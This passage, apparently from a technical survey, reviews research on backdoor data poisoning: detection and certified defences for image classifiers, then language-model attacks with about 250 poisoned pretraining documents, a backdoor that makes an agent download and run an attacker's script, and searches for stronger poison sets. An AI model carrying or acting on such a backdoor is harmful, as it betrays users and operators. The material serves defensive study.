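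Lin and colleagues also tested attacks adapted to RPP. One used a fainter trigger and poisoned 10% of the data to compensate. RPP detected 99.7% of this poison when the classes were equal in size and 46.5% at an imbalance ratio of 200. In another attack, a fifth of the poisoned images carried a noisy trigger and kept their correct labels, which should teach the network to ignore the trigger when noise is present. RPP detected 90.0% of this poison with equal classes and 59.7% at a ratio of 200.

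### Guaranteeing predictions instead

Deep partition aggregation offers a different kind of guarantee, which doesn't require finding the poison. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each, and predicts the class that gets the most votes. One altered sample can affect only one network and therefore one vote. If the winning class leads by more than 18 votes, nine altered samples can't change the result, whatever trigger the attacker uses.

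With the training data split into 50 parts and nine labels changed, Lin and colleagues could certify only 56.2% of predictions on CIFAR-10 as correct, and only 14.8% at a class ratio of 200. Protection against 100 poisoned images would require a lead of more than 200 votes, and therefore at least 201 networks, each trained on about 249 images.

### Why a backdoor can look like a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues take five steps to the conclusion that every defence needs assumptions:

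1. Methods that find outliers with a guarantee rely on knowing the structure of the clean data, for example that it is bell-shaped.
2. Nobody has such a description for collections of photographs.
3. A trigger is a feature, like ears or grass, and an attacker can choose a plausible one. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the network's predictions towards "cat".
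4. Some features work like triggers without any attack. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a network predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes it more likely to predict "deer".
5. The same dataset could therefore come from an attacker or from ordinary photographers. A detector that sees only the dataset has to give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

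The last step applies most strictly to attacks that could have arisen naturally, like the hats. It applies less strictly to five hundred images of cats with identical white squares and the label "airplane", because anyone can see that the labels are wrong. But people can see this only because they know what cats look like, which is also knowledge from outside the dataset.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

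Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attack's own success. Let *g*(*k*) be the average output a network gives for the labelled class on samples with a certain feature, when its training data contains exactly *k* other samples with that feature. The feature's strength is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the effect of adding one more. They assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that appears in the same number of samples. If some natural feature is stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to pick out the attacker's instead.

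To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they trained 100,000 small networks per experiment, mostly on random halves of CIFAR-10. From these they estimated how much including each image in training raises the output on every other image. The detector then searches for a group of images that strongly support one another. The researchers prove that the group with the strongest mutual support is exactly the poisoned set if the trigger is strong enough and the estimates are accurate enough. Finding that group takes too long, so the detector uses an approximate search that the proof doesn't cover.

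In eight attacks, accuracy on triggered images was between 11% and 76% without a defence. Removing the highest-scoring 10% or 20% of the data and retraining raised it to between 83% and 85%, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better in six of the eight tests. It assumes that poisoned samples don't help the network classify clean ones. In one clean-label attack, where that assumption is doubtful, accuracy on triggered images reached only 71.3% with the earlier method, compared with 84.7% with the new detector.

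The new assumption failed at first in one experiment with 2,500 poisoned images. Half of them were enough to teach the backdoor fully, so adding another had almost no effect and the measured strength was near zero. Training on random 30% subsets fixed this. If an attack succeeds, *g* rises steeply somewhere, but the defender has to measure the slope at that point.

An attack might also succeed even when its feature is weak in the training set. Adaptive-Blend, for example, could do this by using a fainter trigger in training than at test time. The eight experiments didn't include such an attack.

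### What trusted data adds to the argument

Trusted data supplies information that the suspect dataset doesn't contain. If a tenth of the cats in the suspect dataset wear hats and none of 30 trusted cats do, this is fairly good evidence of tampering, because 30 random cats from the same source would include no hats only 4% of the time. Trusted data can therefore let a defender distinguish the two datasets in the fifth step.

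The defender now has to assume that the trusted images come from the same source as the clean part of the suspect data. If the trusted images come from a country where people rarely put hats on cats, the comparison is misleading. Each detector also adds its own assumption. Confusion training relies on the trigger's link to its label surviving when the normal task doesn't, SAGE on known poison resembling unknown poison, SCR on poison shifting residuals in a common direction, and RPP on predictions being steadier under noise for poisoned images than for clean ones. Trusted data therefore makes some of the necessary assumptions easier to check, but it doesn't refute the argument.

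Comparing against trusted data also doesn't help with features that naturally act as triggers. Deer in the trusted images have antlers too, so the comparison would correctly find no tampering, but an attacker could still exploit the antlers at test time.

The number of trusted images limits how small a suspicious group the defender can judge. The defender needs 149 trusted images from a class to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a natural group that makes up 2% of that class. For a group of 1%, the number is 299 per class, or about 3,000 across CIFAR-10's ten classes.

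## Poison selection in language-model training data

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, but a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A backdoor in a language model can therefore target a whole behaviour instead of a single class, such as refusing every request, switching to another language or issuing a harmful command. The attack success rate is then the share of triggered prompts that produce the behaviour, so researchers have to define what counts as producing it.

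Many detectors, including spectral signatures, activation clustering and SCAn, examine samples one label at a time, so they cannot be applied directly to web pages, which have no labels. A defender could treat the whole dataset as one class, but the differences between recipes, court rulings and computer code would probably hide any difference caused by the poison. Attackers have a similar problem, since the confidence scores used to choose which reviews to poison for a text classifier have no direct equivalent when the target output is a paragraph instead of a label.

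The data used to pretrain a language model is too large for anyone to read. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text that comes mostly from the web. A model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) might train on 260 billion tokens. If a token is three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,500 years to finish. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of prompts and answers, which people could check more easily.

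### About 250 documents at every size

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs that much. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

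Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured how random the output was by its perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

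With no defence, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents failed to implant the backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model therefore learned the backdoor even though its poison was over 20 times more diluted.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages. Between 50 and 90 poisoned samples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000 samples or 100,000.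 A curve they fitted to these results implies that a training set 100 times larger needs only about a sixth more poisoned samples to reach 80% success.

### Whether the backdoor survives, and whether the poison gets in

The backdoor makes models output gibberish, which is a nuisance but not dangerous, and Anthropic limits its claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest models tested had 13 billion parameters, and the experiments don't show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

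Some evidence suggests that a backdoor might not survive later training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the language-switching backdoor on German questions with English answers, and the attack success rate fell almost to zero. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted in fine-tuning worked more than 90% of the time after the attacker poisoned 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%). A later stage of clean training on human preferences deactivated it.

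In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a more harmful backdoor did survive later training on clean data. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to train the models to operate a computer's command line. The backdoor made the model issue a command that would download and run an attacker's script. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and no defence was in place, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command for 92.7% of triggered prompts at the end of training, compared with 13.1% for the 600-million-parameter model.

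These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a 92.7% success rate would require only about an 8% chance per attempt. That chance is still dangerous in a system that runs commands many times a day.

The attack needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. In a single run with a rare string as the trigger, Hu and colleagues cut the poison from 0.1% of the tokens to 0.0005%, and the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. The smaller dose was still 2,500 short documents with about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more text than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. So 250 documents isn't a general threshold for planting any behaviour in any model.

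The studies' results also differ on preference training, which barely changed Hu and colleagues' backdoor. The difference may come from what the clean data covered. English answers to German questions directly contradict a habit of switching to German, while general harmlessness training doesn't necessarily contradict false information about which command to run.

The attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues note that filters developers run on web text may remove poison before training. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, which would be very long for a comment planted on a web page.

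### Why a near-constant count is hard on detectors

If the number of poisoned documents stays the same while the clean data grows, the poisoned share shrinks towards zero, and the spectral signatures defense needs a greater distance between the poisoned and clean groups. The required distance was about 5.1 units in the earlier example of 100 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones.

If the clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the 600-million-parameter model trains on about 7 million documents and the 13-billion-parameter model on about 155 million. To stand out by the same standard, 250 poisoned documents would have to be about 120 units away in the smaller set and 560 in the larger one. The attack works equally well on both models, but it gets harder to detect as the data grows.

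Anti-backdoor learning isolates a fixed share of the data, the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. Here that would be about 1.5 million documents, nearly all of them clean. Discarding them might do little harm in such a large dataset, but trying to make the model unlearn them could be harmful. Loss-tracking methods also usually follow each sample over several passes through the data, but a language model may see each document only once in pretraining, as Hu and colleagues' models did.

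A filter must also remove nearly all the poisoned documents if the attacker plants many more than the backdoor needs. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor, so removing 60% of 250 would have been enough to prevent it. A filter would have had to remove 96% of 2,500 documents, or 99.6% of 25,000.

Because the poisoned share is so small, a defender could collect clean reference text without inspecting it. A random sample of 10,000 documents from the larger set would have only about a 1.6% chance of containing any of the 250 poisoned ones, though it would also miss many rare kinds of legitimate text.

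### How much the choice of poison set matters

Souly and colleagues used hundreds of random poisoned documents in each training run. Fine-tuning attacks can use far fewer, and the choice of examples then matters a great deal. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to learn three backdoors: refusing harmless requests, outputting a destructive command, and agreeing to harmful requests. Within each setting, they changed only which examples carried the poison, keeping the model, clean data, trigger, behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed.

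Success rates ranged from 3% to 80% across the three settings. The next table shows results from the smaller tests, which used 100 or 200 clean examples and no defence. The last column gives the result of a search that used 1,500 training runs.

| Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | Set found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 4 | 4% | 39% | 72% |
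| Destructive command | 5 | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Harmful compliance | 2 | 28% | 52% | 67% |

Muhamed and colleagues chose to use the smallest number of poisoned examples that gave a noticeable success rate, where selection matters most. With hundreds of examples, the differences between strong and weak ones would probably average out more. The attacks were also fragile. When the researchers doubled the clean data, the selected sets stopped working with one training method, though with another the success rate still reached 71% in some runs.

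### Why individual scores don't add up

A cheaper way to choose a set is to estimate each example's influence, meaning how much it would raise the attack success rate, and take the examples with the highest scores. This assumes that the effects add up. Muhamed and colleagues write the strength of a set *S* as

*R*(*S*) = *c* + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ *b*ᵢⱼ + …,

where the sums run over the examples in *S*. The term *a*ᵢ is the effect of one example, and *b*ᵢⱼ is what changes when two examples appear together. Ranking by individual scores ignores every *b*ᵢⱼ.

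Suppose example A adds 10 percentage points by itself, B adds 9 and C adds 2. A and B have the highest individual scores, but if the model learns much the same thing from both, *b* for that pair might be −8, and together they add only 11 points. If A and C reinforce each other, with a *b* of 15, they add 27. A and B show the redundancy already seen among images, while A and C are complementary, so an example that looks weak in isolation can belong in the strongest set.

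For the refusal backdoor, four copies of the best single example gave a success rate of 0%, and the four examples that were best individually gave 49%. Four examples chosen for how well they worked together gave 76%, although the same method gave 0% with two examples and 33% with three.

The scores are also estimates, so choosing from more candidates can weaken the attack. On a smaller model, Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool from 900 examples to 50,000. The highest total score rose, but the attack success rate fell from 36% to 16%. A larger pool contains more examples whose influence the method overestimates, and ranking by score selects those examples.

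### What one random poison set can tell a tester

Safety researchers often test a model's vulnerability by poisoning one random set of examples. In the refusal setting, 82% of random sets had a success rate of zero, so a tester who tried only one would probably conclude that the attack doesn't work. The tester would need to try 16 sets for a 95% chance of seeing it work at all. Even the best of 1,500 random sets was far weaker than the set found by search.

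Testing a defence on one random set of poisoned samples has the same weakness, because a low attack success rate afterwards may only mean that the poison was weak to begin with. Testers can reduce this problem by trying many sets and reporting the spread of results, along with how much effort they allowed the attacker. Muhamed and colleagues report that one of their smaller searches took about 76 hours on a graphics processor, and a determined attacker could run a search of that length.

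The selected sets were not tested against detectors, and the search was not tried on pretraining data. Stronger sets might be easier or harder to detect, and the image studies provide evidence for both.

### Searching text for poisoned examples

The simplest filters run each example through a small language model and flag those with high perplexity, meaning the model predicts the text poorly. This would probably catch the gibberish documents, but it fails when the poison reads smoothly. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies poison hidden in benchmarks and in the training data that people offer for improving benchmark scores. At a false positive rate of 5%, the perplexity filter found 2.8% of the poisoned examples based on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Random flagging would have found about 5%. The filter did worse because the poisoned text was more predictable than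 the clean text.

More elaborate anomaly detectors haven't done much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Each method flagged 2% of the data, and most configurations found no poison at all. Random flagging would have found about two poisoned examples. The attack was designed to extract private training data, so it isn't a standard backdoor, but its poison also looked like ordinary material for the task.

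Several signals from image detection have been tried on text, with mixed results:

- **Groups in latent representations.** Activation clustering worked on film reviews in 2018, with a classifier and a lot of poison. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tried spectral signatures on models that write code, using poison with no explicit trigger. The best F1 score was 0.34, when 20% of the data was poisoned. Flagging every sample would have scored 0.33.
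- **Loss.** *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also tested a filter that flags examples with high loss after two passes of fine-tuning. The chance that a random poisoned example had a higher loss than a random clean one was between 0% and 2.9% on three tasks. The filter was useless as designed, but these numbers imply that flagging *low* loss would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. Anti-backdoor learning relies on the same difference in images.
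- **Uncertainty during training.** The coreset method ABCS weakened backdoors in film-review classifiers, which choose a label and don't generate text.

Other detectors use gradients, which don't require class labels. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) computes a gradient for each sample, groups the samples by gradient and discards the smaller group. That could work in fine-tuning, but among 155 million documents the smaller group would almost certainly be some ordinary kind of text rather than the poison. Instead of grouping samples, *GradSentry* (2026) measures how evenly each sample's gradient spreads over different directions, and reports that the gradients of poisoned samples spread more evenly than those of clean ones. The method still needs a separate gradient for every sample, and its experiments cover only fine-tuning.

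It's unclear whether anyone has tested SPECTRE, SCAn or confusion training on models that generate text. All three rely on class labels, so they would first need something to replace those labels.

Data-level defences may fail even when the defender knows the attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests six such defences, some of them tuned by a defender who knows the exact method and target, and concludes that poisoning can survive data-level defences. As a control, it removes 10% of the samples at random, which shows how much of a filter's effect comes from having less data.

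A defender can also examine the trained model instead of the data. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does this for poisoning that has no trigger and affects a whole task, such as writing verse. The method finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most, then searches the model's answers for wording that keeps recurring but never appears in the original model's answers. In tests on 216 poisoned models, it detected stronger attacks more often, and it raised few false alarms on clean models. The defender needs access to the original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. The method flags a model only if the same new wording appears in at least 60% of its answers to a task, so it misses weaker attacks.
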